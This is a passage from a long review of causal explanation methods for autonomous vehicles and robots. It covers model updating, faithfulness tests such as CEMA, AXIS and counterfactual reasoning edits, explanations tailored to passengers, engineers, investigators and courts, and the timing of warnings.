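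Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to solve such problems in real time, and plan to store explanations for expected situations in advance. That would make answers fast, but someone would have to recalculate the stored explanations after every update, which would bring back the problem of the outdated rule.

CEMA's running time depends mainly on its simulations. The simulators in the crash analysis took one to four seconds per run, and at that speed 100 runs in a row would take between 100 seconds and nearly seven minutes. A simpler simulator would be faster, and a car with enough processors could run many simulations at once, since none depends on another. Running fewer simulations would also help. Gyevnar and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 and found that CEMA identified the right causes even with few simulations, though with less confidence.

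These times leave out the work of keeping a stored model current, which the system has to do beforehand to answer questions quickly. For Castri and colleagues, re-estimating the probabilities takes about a tenth of a second after the robot's two-minute recording. Relearning the graph would take minutes of computing and hours of new data.

### What current systems really update

Many systems described as adaptive keep the causal model fixed and only fill in new values. Others revise its parameters, and a few change its structure within limits that their designers set.

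| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' patrolling robot | Readings of the robot's motion | The whole causal network |
| Alkhiyami and colleagues' framework | Assumptions about current conditions | The models of expected and actual behaviour |
| Parra-Ullauri and colleagues' base stations | The recorded history, and event patterns if developers edit them | The kinds of event that the software can record |
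| Castri and colleagues' mobile robot | Probabilities, during a short calibration before use | The causal graph |
| ROS-Causal | Arrows, relearned from batches of data | The list of variables |
| Howard and Kunze's traffic model | Which vehicles are in the scene | The equations for each vehicle |

The clearest case of continuous parameter updating comes from computer networks. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps re-estimating how a system's settings affect its response times. It combines ordinary monitoring with deliberate changes to the settings, chosen to learn a lot without disturbing the service much. The resulting model was accurate in tests. The method assumes that engineers already know the causal graph, because the hardware and software largely determine it and it seldom changes during operation. This assumption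 is reasonable between software updates but fails when an update like the one that added R is installed.

*CRAFTER* (Hajj Hassan, Conan and colleagues, 2026) uses causal graphs to manage networks of sensors and to explain the networks' performance to experts. In its example, a graph for the Louvre would show that more visitors mean more work for the museum's computers, so the system could add capacity before the computers slow down. The paper describes the graph as "continuously updated", but also says that it is learned at design time. CRAFTER adapted 25 per cent better than methods without causal graphs. This result shows that the graph is useful for making decisions, but not that it stays correct when the causes change.

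*Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (2026) proposes that each operational event trigger a local update to a shared store of causal relations, with no retraining or downtime. A relation would enter the store only if its reliability exceeded a set threshold. This is a sensible safeguard against coincidences, but a rare cause might take a long time to reach the threshold.

For systems that explain their own behaviour, revising the model's structure has mostly been proposed rather than implemented, as with Schwammberger's causal diagrams and the learning step of MAB-EX. Beyer and colleagues rank self-explaining systems on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. At level 4, it can adapt its explanations to a user's needs. Among the studies they found up to April 2025, no working system got past level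 2.

ROS-Causal and the traffic model of Howard and Kunze can change their structure without a complete redesign, but neither could have discovered R on its own. Neither system used its changing model to explain its actions to a user.

### A test that could settle the dispute

A fair comparison would give the same simulated car three explanation systems. The first would use a fixed stored model, the second would revise its stored model, and the third would run new simulations for each question. The testers would then make changes without telling any of the systems. They might install the software that adds R, make the road more slippery, and flood part of a lane when none of the systems has a variable for water.

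After each change, the testers would ask all three systems the same questions. They could find the correct answers by rerunning the car's actual software in the true simulated world with one condition altered. The questions should include many cases in which L, G and R are all 1. In random driving, these might make up only 5 per cent of the lane changes the route requires, so a system could get all of them wrong and still score well overall.

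The testers would record how many explanations were correct, how many lane changes each system took to recover from a change, and how long each answer took. They would also count unnecessary revisions, since a system that revised its model after every odd event might recover quickly and still be unreliable. They should also ask about journeys made before the change, to check that a revised system does not explain old decisions with the new rule.

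If the revised model became accurate again within a few lane changes and still produced answers in under a second, there would be little reason to run 100 simulations for each question. If its explanations still cited the slowing car when the route alone was a sufficient explanation, and the new simulations avoided this error, the results would favor the approach of Gyevnar and colleagues. Both systems might also fail to include the flooded lane in their explanations. Engineers would then need to work on how a system acquires new variables, because neither storing a model nor rebuilding it adds them.

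## Do the explanations report the real causes?

A system with an up-to-date causal model can still give false explanations. A passenger might be told that our car changed lanes because the car ahead was slowing, which sounds reasonable even if the real cause was the route. In that case the explanation is a rationalisation, a plausible reason that did not produce the behaviour, whereas a faithful explanation names the real cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's underlying reasoning, and warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide faults.

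### Explaining from logs alone

A language model can generate a fluent explanation from a log of positions, speeds and manoeuvres without a causal model. The explanation can draw on anything in the log, whereas CEMA can mention only the features its designers listed. A language model can also handle loosely worded questions, but the researchers had to code questions by hand for CEMA. People, too, explain their own actions without access to the workings of their brains, and reasons that fit the situation are usually good enough for their listeners.

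The approach works best when the system records its reasons. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses general-purpose AI models to explain unexpected behaviour by an assistive robot. The explanations were accurate as long as the robot's own models contained representations that make sense in English. If our car's planner logged an expected cost of 9.4 for overtaking the truck and 10 for staying behind it, a language model would have most of what it needed to explain the choice from the planner's own calculation.

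A log of movements alone is much weaker evidence because it can fit several rules, as it did with "C = L and G" and "C = G". The language model then has to choose between them using what it has learned about human drivers. Gyevnar and colleagues saw this problem in 2023 when they gave GPT-3.5 written descriptions of their four test scenes. It gave acceptable reasons for a lane change and for merging into a queue. In the other two scenes, the car entered a junction and a roundabout without giving way because its planner predicted that the other vehicle would not get in its way. GPT-3.5 mostly replied that the car should have given way, which explains the traffic rules rather than the planner's decision. Current models are far more capable, but their greater knowledge of human drivers helps only if the car drives like a human.

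Anyone explaining a decision from a log also knows what happened next. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of this knowledge on explanations, using 100 scenes of hard braking, stops and sharp turns. A language model decides what the car should do, and why, from the same 12 images under two conditions. In one condition, the prompt also contains ten points from the path the car actually took. If the model gives a reason to brake only when the prompt shows that the car braked, it is probably justifying a known result.

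### When a plausible reason is enough

A driver stopped at the roadworks may only want to know whether to keep waiting. The explanation "Another car is coming through the narrow section" answers that question if it is true, regardless of how the software reached its decision.

People who use an explanation to predict or change a system need it to give the real cause, not just a plausible one. Suppose a car slows for a speed bump while a pedestrian waits at the kerb, and the explanation cites the pedestrian. The passenger will expect the car to slow for the next pedestrian too, but it may not if there is no speed bump. An engineer would examine the wrong part of the software, and a collision investigator could reach the wrong verdict. Marfil and colleagues describe causality as a basis for robots that people can regard as credible, safe and reliable. But a false explanation can also be credible,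 and it could do harm because people would believe it.

### CEMA and the planner's designers

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated scenes: a lane change, a junction, a roundabout and a merge. For each scene, they took an expert account of the car's behaviour from the paper that introduced its planner, IGP2. They ran 100 simulations per question, and the main causes CEMA found agreed with the expert accounts in all four scenes. For the lane change, CEMA ranked a shorter trip as the main purpose and the other vehicle's cutting in and slowing down among the mechanistic causes.

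The experts had designed the planner, so their accounts are worth more than an onlooker's. But two of them also co-wrote the CEMA paper, and the researchers themselves judged how well the experts' accounts agreed with CEMA's, without scoring the agreement. In the merging scene, CEMA found an additional cause that the expert account doesn't mention: the vehicle at the head of the queue was stationary. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that if that vehicle had moved, the whole queue would have moved, and the driver who left a gap could not have done so. They are probably right, though the expert account can't settle it, and researchers could test it by making the first vehicle move in the simulator.

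The researchers also added traffic, which gave the lane-change scene 20 vehicles and 180 features. CEMA still ranked the original causes highest. This test is the most convincing because they had made sure the car behaved as before, which gave them good reason to think most of the new features were irrelevant.

CEMA's rankings also stayed stable with fewer simulations, across 50 random samples of each size, and with poorer predictions about other drivers. This rules out the possibility that the rankings were a fluke of one sample, but they could still be consistently biased. For example, if the lane change itself makes the other vehicle "slower than us", a larger sample would make that false cause look more certain.

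### AXIS with and without its simulator

To test AXIS, which lets a language model query a simulator, Gyevnár and colleagues wrote 22 questions about ten driving scenes. Two of the scenes had irrational drivers and three had hidden vehicles. Five language models answered each question from the log alone and again with AXIS.

A sixth language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness against an expert account. It also used the explanation to predict the car's destination and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options each time. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the log alone and the second is for AXIS.

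| Model | Correctness | Destination predicted | Next manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56 per cent of destinations and 53 per cent of manoeuvres. With explanations written from logs, it averaged 52 and 53 per cent, so those explanations did not help. AXIS raised the average for destinations to 65 per cent, its best result.

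The results for manoeuvres are much weaker. Accuracy fell for three of the five models, and the overall average rose only because Llama went from 6 correct predictions to 14. The other four models' combined total fell from 52 to 49 correct predictions out of 88.

The correctness scores also partly support explaining from logs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.73 without the simulator, higher than GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama scored with it. The choice of language model could therefore matter more than access to a simulator.

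All five correctness scores were higher with AXIS, but the comparison was unfair. AXIS produces an explanation after each round of questioning, about five on average, and the researchers reported the one to which the judge gave the best combination of correctness and preference scores. The log-only method had one attempt. If the judge gave every explanation 2, 3 or 4 at random, a single attempt would average 3, but the best of five independent attempts would average about 3.9. That increase, from selection alone, is larger than any in the table. A car on the road could not make this selection because it would have no expert account to compare its explanations with.

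The averages over all rounds are more mixed. In the scene that resembles our lane change, all five models scored higher for correctness with AXIS than with the log. In the merging scene and in a scene that ends in a collision, three of the five scored lower with AXIS. These averages somewhat understate how well AXIS works, because they include early rounds in which a model had seen only one or two simulations.

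With 22 questions, one answer changes a prediction score by 4.5 percentage points. With margins of error of two standard errors, the ranges with and without AXIS overlap for every model on all three measures. The researchers had also used the judge's correctness scores on three of the ten scenes to choose the information in the prompts.

Gyevnár and colleagues argue that counterfactual queries matter, citing DeepSeek-V3, which used them less and had the lowest correctness score. But DeepSeek-V3 also scored lowest without the simulator, and its score rose more with the simulator than those of three other models. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested. They would probably write better explanations with or without the simulator, and these results cannot show whether it would still make a difference.

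### Why agreement with experts is not enough

Expert accounts can contain plain mistakes. In one AXIS scene, the car moves into the right lane to prepare for a right turn, but the expert account that the judge used as its answer key describes it moving left. A correct description of the manoeuvre would have contradicted the key.

An expert and an explanation system can also agree on the wrong cause. If an autonomous car changes lanes to follow its route while the car ahead happens to slow, an expert watching a video and a language model working from the log would probably both cite the slowing car.

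GPT-3.5's answer about the lane change, for example, gave avoiding a collision as the main reason, and Gyevnar and colleagues judged that it had identified the causes correctly. But in CEMA's simulations of the same scene, changing lanes and staying differed most in the time to the destination.

For *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 camera images, a map and the positions and speeds of the vehicles in 3,189 traffic samples, and asked it which objects were influencing the recorded car. Human reviewers corrected at least one item in 46 per cent of the samples. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal status, most often from cause to irrelevant. The error rate per object was lower, since each sample contains many objects, but the model's tendency to identify too many causes is a concern for explanations based on logs. The corrections were themselves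 expert judgements, and nobody could rerun the original drives to check them.

Predicting behaviour looks like a more objective test, but in the AXIS version, an explanation that mentions where the car is going will help the judge predict its destination whether or not the stated cause is right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which an observer predicts what a model will do when the input changes slightly. If the explanation for our car's lane change is that the car ahead slowed, the observer will predict that our car would otherwise have stayed in its lane. Rerunning the software without the slowdown shows whether that is true. The paper concludes that language models' explanations of their own answers do help with such predictions, which is the best recent evidence in favour of such explanations.

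Even on this test, people can do well by using common sense instead of the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predict a language model's answer to a follow-up question. One example in the instructions is about whether people in Brazil commonly speak Portuguese, and anyone who knows Brazil could predict the model's answer without an explanation. The researchers ask participants to write down how they reached each prediction and discourage reasons based only on personal opinion.

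### Planting a known cause

A stronger test is to build a cause into the system and check whether it appears in the explanation. Engineers could program a simulated car to slow down whenever it passes a yellow vehicle. The rule needs to be odd, because a language model might guess a sensible one without any evidence.

The test also needs drives in which the cause only appears to be present. In 50 of 100 drives, the engineers could switch the rule off and let the car slow for a sharp bend while a yellow vehicle is nearby. A system that always names the yellow vehicle as the cause would then be right in 50 drives, as would one that always names the bend.

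CEMA would currently fail this test because its features do not include colour. A language model working from logs could succeed only if the logs recorded colour and covered enough drives to reveal the pattern. AXIS could remove the yellow vehicle and test whether the car still slowed, but it would need further tests to identify the colour as the cause.

Han and colleagues came close to this design when they put known faults into a simulated spacecraft's camera system and checked whether their method could identify them. But their method had a list of the possible faults, which made the task much easier. A planted rule is also simpler than most of the logic in a real controller, so a method that finds it may still miss subtler causes.

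### Changing the reasons and the road

Engineers can also intervene on the system they want explained. This is most needed for vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images, generate written reasoning that looks like an explanation, and then produce a path for the car. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that the reasoning can be coherent without having any causal link to the driving decision, and calls for intervention tests.

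Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran such tests on four models. They changed the written reasoning while keeping the images the same, for example by turning a decision to steer left into one to steer right. Then they measured how far the path moved. A path may shift slightly after any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

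effect of the content = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in metres. The last column gives the number of scenes in which the car's path ended on the side stated in the unedited reasoning.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Reasoning deleted | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated direction |
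|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning, but rewriting its decision moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras. Its stated directions were no better than chance.

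The last result may slightly overstate the number of mismatches. The researchers compared the stated direction with the side on which the path ended, so a small move to the left on a road that bends right could count as a mismatch. Rewriting the text tests whether it affects the driving, but an explanation can name the real cause without affecting the driving. For example, a network might detect a slowing car, brake for it and separately write that it is braking for that car.

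Manalu and colleagues tested the stated causes by editing the camera images. For three of the models, they removed the object that the model had given as its reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasoning never cited the missing object. This is encouraging because it shows that the reasons depend on what is in the scene.

However, the path did not always change with the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for moving slightly to the right was a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, the stated reasoning changed to moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path hardly changed. The truck was therefore not a but-for cause of the original path. The researchers describe such cases but do not report how common they are.

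Chembu and colleagues tried a similar edit in a single scene. They replaced the written reasoning with text that called for quite different behaviour, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect for this model, and their results deserve more weight because they used 349 driving events.

The main part of *CausalDriveBench* uses 7,285 questions to test whether models understand the causes in a scene. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for random guessing. Four models did worse than guessing, partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Across the models, accuracy barely correlated with how closely their planned paths matched the recorded ones (r = −0.1). Good driving is therefore poor evidence that a model can explain traffic. But the questions are about the scene in general, so even a perfect score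 would not show that a model can explain its own decisions.

### The lack of a standard test

Few researchers who study self-explaining systems have run tests as demanding as these. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 papers and counted 24 self-explaining approaches, but only by interpreting their definition generously. Most of the 24 were concepts or early prototypes.

There is no standard way to evaluate explanations, so researchers choose whatever measure seems to suit their own system, such as accuracy, fidelity to the system or usefulness to people. Gyevnar and colleagues tested whether CEMA's explanations stay stable under small changes, but none of the 24 papers in the review ran such a test. The 2026 driving studies came after the review's literature search, and they also use different tests from one another.

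Agreeing on a standard will be hard because the available tests measure different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls validating faithfulness an open problem, since researchers cannot observe a language model's reasoning directly and their indirect tests rest on different assumptions. Among the driving models, for example, AutoVLA does better than Alpamayo-1.5 when the test is whether the path matches the stated direction, but worse when the test is whether rewriting the decision changes the path.

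## What different audiences need, and how causes are put into words

After a sudden stop, a passenger may want a one-sentence explanation, while an accident investigator may want several pages. Researchers disagree about whether both explanations can come from one causal model. Schwammberger and Klös propose deriving every version from the same design model and leaving out details that a given audience cannot use. This keeps the versions consistent, so the passenger and the investigator are given the same cause for the stop.

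Some researchers think audiences differ in what they ask about, as well as in how much detail they want. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) found two main approaches in research on self-driving cars: describing the driving situation to ordinary users in simple language or pictures, and showing experts the algorithms and sensor data behind a decision. If the two kinds of explanation draw on different variables, rewording one will not produce the other.

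### Who the audiences are

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts audiences into three classes. Class A includes passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and "auxiliary drivers", who ride in the car and can take over some of the driving. Class B consists of developers and repair technicians, and Class C consists of regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers.

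These classes are broad. A passenger and a cyclist both belong to Class A, but the passenger wants to know why the car braked, and the cyclist wants to know what it will do next. They also need different channels, since a cyclist cannot see a screen inside the car. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) describes a design study for pedestrians with reduced mobility, which found that visual cues mattered most to them and were best placed on street infrastructure.

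The survey does not list remote operators, who supervise driverless vehicles from a control centre and help when one gets stuck. The nearest role it lists is the auxiliary driver, who can see the road directly, while a remote operator depends on what the car transmits.

The University of York uses the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving car had failed to recognise, to show how audiences' needs differ. It asks what warning the car could have given its driver, what developers would need for debugging, and what regulators would need for their investigation. The driver's warning is the hardest to produce, because a car that has not recognised a pedestrian has nothing to trigger a request for help.

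### How researchers studied passengers' needs

Omeiza ran an online study with 101 people in the UK. They looked at 24 driving scenes, each shown as a series of still pictures, and imagined being passengers in the self-driving car. Captions explained the car's actions, and each of four groups saw a different kind. Participants then took a quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions about scenes without captions. They had to identify who had broken a traffic rule, predict the car's next action, or choose the statement that best fitted the scene.

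| Caption | What it contained | Average quiz score | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | The reason for the action | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | The reason the car did not do something else | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | The result of a different action | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | The action, with no reason | 16.1 | 2.83 |

Random guessing would give a score of 7.5. The "why not" group did best overall and beat every other group at identifying who had broken a rule. This fits the theory that people want contrastive explanations.

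However, the captions differed in more than their contrast. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" template ended by emphatically stating the road rule or what the sign meant. For collisions, it also included why the car was in the right and why it had not reacted in time. Many of the quiz questions were about rules, so this extra information could account for part of the group's advantage.

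Participants rated the "why" captions highest, although the "why not" group learned more. A designer therefore has to decide whether an explanation should satisfy passengers or teach them how the car behaves. In their comments, participants generally preferred short explanations with enough information, and some in both the "why" and "why not" groups complained of information overload.

Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, studied a driving instructor who thought aloud as he drove through London. They analysed three hours of video containing 87 stops and 60 lane changes. The instructor usually began with an observation, mentioning the type of road user, what it was doing and where it was. He then announced his plan, sometimes with the relevant road rule, and saved general remarks for when the car was moving steadily. When there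 was a lot to see, he chose the most relevant things to mention.

The instructor also made counterfactual comments, such as saying that going around a bus would have left him stuck behind another vehicle. His commentary is a useful model for engineers, but it comes from one specially trained person. Passengers might not want to hear so much of it on every journey.

### Selecting and ordering the causes

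Suppose our car is driving at 36 km/h towards a junction where its light is green. It brakes hard, and the car behind bumps into it. The causal model contains this chain:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | A parked lorry hid the side road until our car was 15 metres from the junction |
| 2 | A van in the side road rolled over its stop line |
| 3 | A neural network estimated a 70 per cent chance that the van would pull out |
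| 4 | The planner compared an expected cost of 70 for continuing with a cost of 20 for braking |
| 5 | After 0.2 seconds, our car braked at 5 metres per second squared and stopped 3 metres from the junction |
| 6 | The car behind, which was following at 8 metres, hit ours at low speed |

The planner assigns a penalty of 100 units to a collision with the van, so the expected penalty for continuing is 0.7 × 100 = 70. Our car would have kept going if the network's estimate had been below 20 per cent.

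To turn the chain into a sentence, the system first selects which causes to mention. Omeiza and colleagues' commentary system does this with decision trees, which predict the car's action from a series of yes-or-no tests. It scores each feature of the scene with a version of SHAP, then selects the highest-scoring feature and any others that score more than half as much. If the van scored 0.40, our planned route 0.25 and the green light 0.10, the explanation would include the van and the route.

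This rule keeps explanations short, but it inherits the weaknesses of SHAP scores. In one of Omeiza's examples, the car stops behind a stationary vehicle at a red light, and the explanation mentions only the light. A passenger might expect the car to move as soon as the light turns green, even if the vehicle in front hasn't moved.

As with the lane change, which causes to mention depends on the question. The van is enough to explain why our car stopped, but if the passenger asks why it stopped so suddenly, the answer has to include the lorry. If our car had detected the van rolling forward from 30 metres away, it could have stopped in the same place by braking at 2 metres per second squared. A tree trained only to predict whether the car stops would probably give the lorry a low score.

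The system also has to decide how much detail to include and how certain to sound. Omeiza's trees were correct in 75 per cent of test cases, and they learned from the instructor's driving, so he calls their explanations approximate. The system measures its own uncertainty by the entropy of the training examples that reached the same point in the tree:

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of those examples in which the driver took action i. S is 0.47 if nine in ten were stops and the rest were moves, and 1 if they were evenly divided. In one sample scene, the system mistook a lane change for driving on and explained an action that the car had not taken. The entropy S was higher there than in the other three samples, so a high value could be a useful sign that the system should express doubt or give no explanation.

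The next choice is whether to put the observation or the action first. The instructor put the observation first, as in "There's a van edging out, so I'm stopping." Written explanations usually start with the action. Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Blocks*, analysed the sentences in BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with human-written explanations, and found that most name the car, then its action, then sometimes a place or a cause, as in "The car slows down to let the pedestrian cross."

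The difference is probably because the instructor was preparing a listener for something that had not happened yet, while the writers were describing an action already on the video. A system could use the instructor's order before our car brakes and the writers' order afterwards.

### Templates, grammar rules and language models

Zadeh and colleagues found that people reuse a small number of sentence patterns. They argue that a system could therefore choose from a short list of templates, which developers can control and audit. For the junction, a template with slots for the vehicle, action, place and cause would produce "The car stopped at the junction because a van edged out."

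Zadeh and colleagues' evidence is strongest for routine driving in the United States. Much of their collection covers following other vehicles, obeying signals and keeping to the speed limit, while roundabouts and road closures are rare. They also leave user testing to future work.

Templates can fail when the causes don't fit the slots. If the system put the lorry in the cause slot above, the passenger would read that the car stopped because a lorry hid the side road. The lorry made the stop sudden, but the car would have stopped for the van even if the lorry hadn't been there.

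A rule-based generator is more flexible. SimpleNLG, which CEMA uses, takes a specification of the content, such as the subject and verb, and applies English grammar rules. An engineer can therefore get "we stopped", "we will stop" and "we would have stopped" from nearly the same specification. CEMA's designers chose it over neural text generation because they had too little annotated data and wanted to avoid invented content. Its sentences are grammatical but can be stiff, as in one of CEMA's answers to a passenger, "It would've increased the time to the goal."

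In AXIS, a language model writes the explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues give it the simulation results in a prepared prompt, which controls the information the model receives but not everything it writes. Given our chain, a language model might add that the van driver was distracted, which is plausible but unsupported by the data.

| Method | Control | Fluency | Risk of invention |
|---|---|---|---|
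| Fixed templates | Engineers can check every pattern in advance | Repetitive, and awkward for unusual events | Low, though a wrongly filled slot gives a false sentence |
| SimpleNLG | Engineers choose the content, and the program handles grammar | Grammatical but sometimes stiff | Low, with the same weakness |
| Language models | Engineers control the input and instructions | Natural, and good at follow-up questions | Higher, because the model can add causes or certainty |

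Templates are safer while the car is braking, because the message has to be short and there is no time to check it. A language model is more useful afterwards, when a passenger may ask several questions. The system could then reject any cause in the model's draft that is missing from the causal chain. This would catch the mention of the distracted driver, but it could miss subtler errors, such as a claim that the van was the only cause.

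### One stop, four explanations

The table shows how the system could explain the stop to four people.

| Audience | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Passenger | "We braked hard because a van edged out of the side road. A parked lorry had hidden it." |
| Remote operator | "Stopped at the junction after braking for a van. The car behind has hit us at low speed. The van is still blocking our lane. Waiting for your approval to move." |
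| Engineer | "Van detected at 15 m, behind a parked lorry. Estimated chance of pulling out 0.7, braking threshold 0.2. Braked at 5 m/s² after 0.2 s." |
| Accident investigator | "Our light was green, and the van had crossed its stop line. Our car braked from 36 km/h at 5 m/s² and stopped 3 m from the junction. The following car was 8 m behind and hit ours. The 0.7 chance that the van would pull out was the software's estimate." |

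The passenger's version drops the probabilities and costs but keeps the lorry, because the passenger needs the suddenness explained. It uses "edged out" because the van had only crossed its line. "A van was about to hit us" would present the network's estimate as fact.

The remote operator has to decide what the car should do next, so the lorry no longer matters, and the message adds that the van is still blocking the lane and that the car is waiting. Both facts come from the car's current sensor readings and plan, and neither is a cause of the stop.

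An engineer needs the numbers that the passenger's version leaves out. The gap between 0.7 and 0.2 shows that a small error in the estimate would not have changed the decision. The engineer might then check whether the car should slow down earlier when a parked vehicle hides a side road. The bump from behind can go in a separate report, unless the engineer is working on how the planner calculates the cost of braking.

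The investigator's version adds the traffic signals and the following car, and separates measurements from estimates. It should come with the software version and the saved copy of the causal model. The investigator may ask whether the following car would still have hit ours if ours had braked more gently. Answering that requires a traffic simulator, because the chain does not describe how the following driver reacts.

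Two of Omeiza's algorithms work from decision trees but produce very different output for different audiences. The one for explaining collision risk lists every cause as a numerical range, which he considers useful for developers. The one for explaining driving actions selects a few causes and puts them into ordinary English.

### When to explain

A car can explain an action before, during or after it. According to Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, an explanation given well before an event can contain more detail than one given during an emergency. For example, a car that is about to hand control to a human driver can describe the situation ahead, but during emergency braking it has time for only a few words.

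Zadeh and colleagues recommend giving only the main cause in urgent situations, because a list would add to the passenger's mental workload. Our car would then give "Braking for a van" during the stop and the fuller version a few seconds later. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to agree that near-crashes and emergencies need explaining, but were less inclined to want explanations of ordinary driving. The need for an explanation is therefore often greatest in situations that leave little time to give one.

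Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues argued in *Explain It for Safety* (2025) that a well-timed explanation can also make the event itself less dangerous. In their main example, a self-driving car suddenly finds an obstacle in its lane. It can brake and hit the obstacle, leave the road, or swerve into the opposite lane, where another car is approaching. If it explains the problem to the approaching car, that car may move aside.

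The analysis treats a conflict between two cars as a game. The cars are in conflict if each could reach its goals by controlling the other, but no plan achieves the goals of both. Engineers first list the ways an explanation could resolve the conflict. They then consider what the other car might be, such as a self-driving car certified to help others, an uncertified one or a car with a human driver. For each, they estimate the risk without an explanation. Finally, they repeat the analysis with an ideal explanation and check whether the risk falls to a tolerable level.

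In the example, a certified car would give way after receiving the explanation because one of its top goals is to be helpful, but an uncertified car might not, since its goals are unknown. This reasoning is a sensible way to decide whether a warning system is worth developing, but it is not yet evidence that explanations prevent crashes. Schwammberger and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

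Their ideal explanation also arrives instantly and is easy for the recipient to understand. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 50 km/h, get about 28 metres closer every second. A message between cars might still arrive in time, but a human driver who has to hear a sentence and react to it could easily be too late to avoid a collision.

The best message for people in danger may not include a cause. In another example, a cyclist is about to join the road in front of a self-driving car. Schwammberger and colleagues prefer "Don't merge!" to a longer request that includes the reason, because the cyclist can understand it faster. This is good advice, but it is a better argument for clear warnings than for causal explanations.

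They also show how a system could turn a formal cause into a sentence for a passenger. The explanation model contains three reasons for swerving into the opposite lane: that lane is relatively free, the car cannot brake safely before the obstacle, and the roadside is blocked. Their sentence mentions the obstacle and the two rejected options but omits that the opposite lane is relatively free, which a passenger heading towards oncoming traffic would probably find most reassuring.

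### What courts need

Courts usually need explanations after an accident, when someone claims compensation. Buiten and colleagues derive what these explanations should contain from the general elements of such a claim. To win against a manufacturer, the injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. To win against the user, the injured person usually has to show that the user breached a duty, for example by failing to monitor the system, and that the breach caused the harm.

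A causal model of the stop helps mainly with causation. It can show that our car braked because of the van and that the lorry made the braking sudden, but not whether the manufacturer had tested the car at junctions with hidden side roads, how often other cars in the fleet brake for vans that then don't move, or whether the advertising promised that the car could drive itself. Buiten and colleagues say that courts may need such information to judge whether a product was defective.

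IEEE 7001, a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, treats advisers in litigation as a separate audience. Buiten and colleagues report that the standard emphasises records of how the developers built the system, including their risk assessments and audit trails. A car could not reconstruct these records from its causal model, however detailed.

The law is a less certain guide. Buiten and colleagues wrote when the EU's AI Act and new product liability rules were still proposals, so their account of the general elements of a claim is more dependable than their remarks on particular legislation. According to Omeiza and colleagues' survey, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires meaningful information about decisions based on people's data. Our car braked because of sensor readings of a van, not data about a person, so the regulation is a weak basis for a general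 duty to explain driving decisions.

One causal model can therefore give the passenger, engineer and investigator consistent reasons for the car's decision, as long as it includes the planner's calculations as well as the traffic. The remote operator also needs live information, and a court needs the manufacturer's records. Courts may also ask what the system told its users before and during the event, to judge whether they should have intervened, so the car should store the exact words and time of every explanation, including "Braking for a van".

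## Do the explanations help people?

An explanation can name the real cause of a lane change and suit its audience without helping the passenger. Researchers who test whether explanations help have measured at least four outcomes: whether people like the explanation, whether they trust the system more after hearing it, whether they get better at predicting what the system will do, and whether they act better, for example by stopping a car that is about to make a mistake or moving a box that blocks a robot.

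Success on one of these measures does not reliably predict success on the others. In Omeiza's driving quiz, people learned most from the "why not" captions but gave the "why" captions higher ratings. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), inconsistent evaluations often lead to conflicting conclusions.

### When more trust does harm

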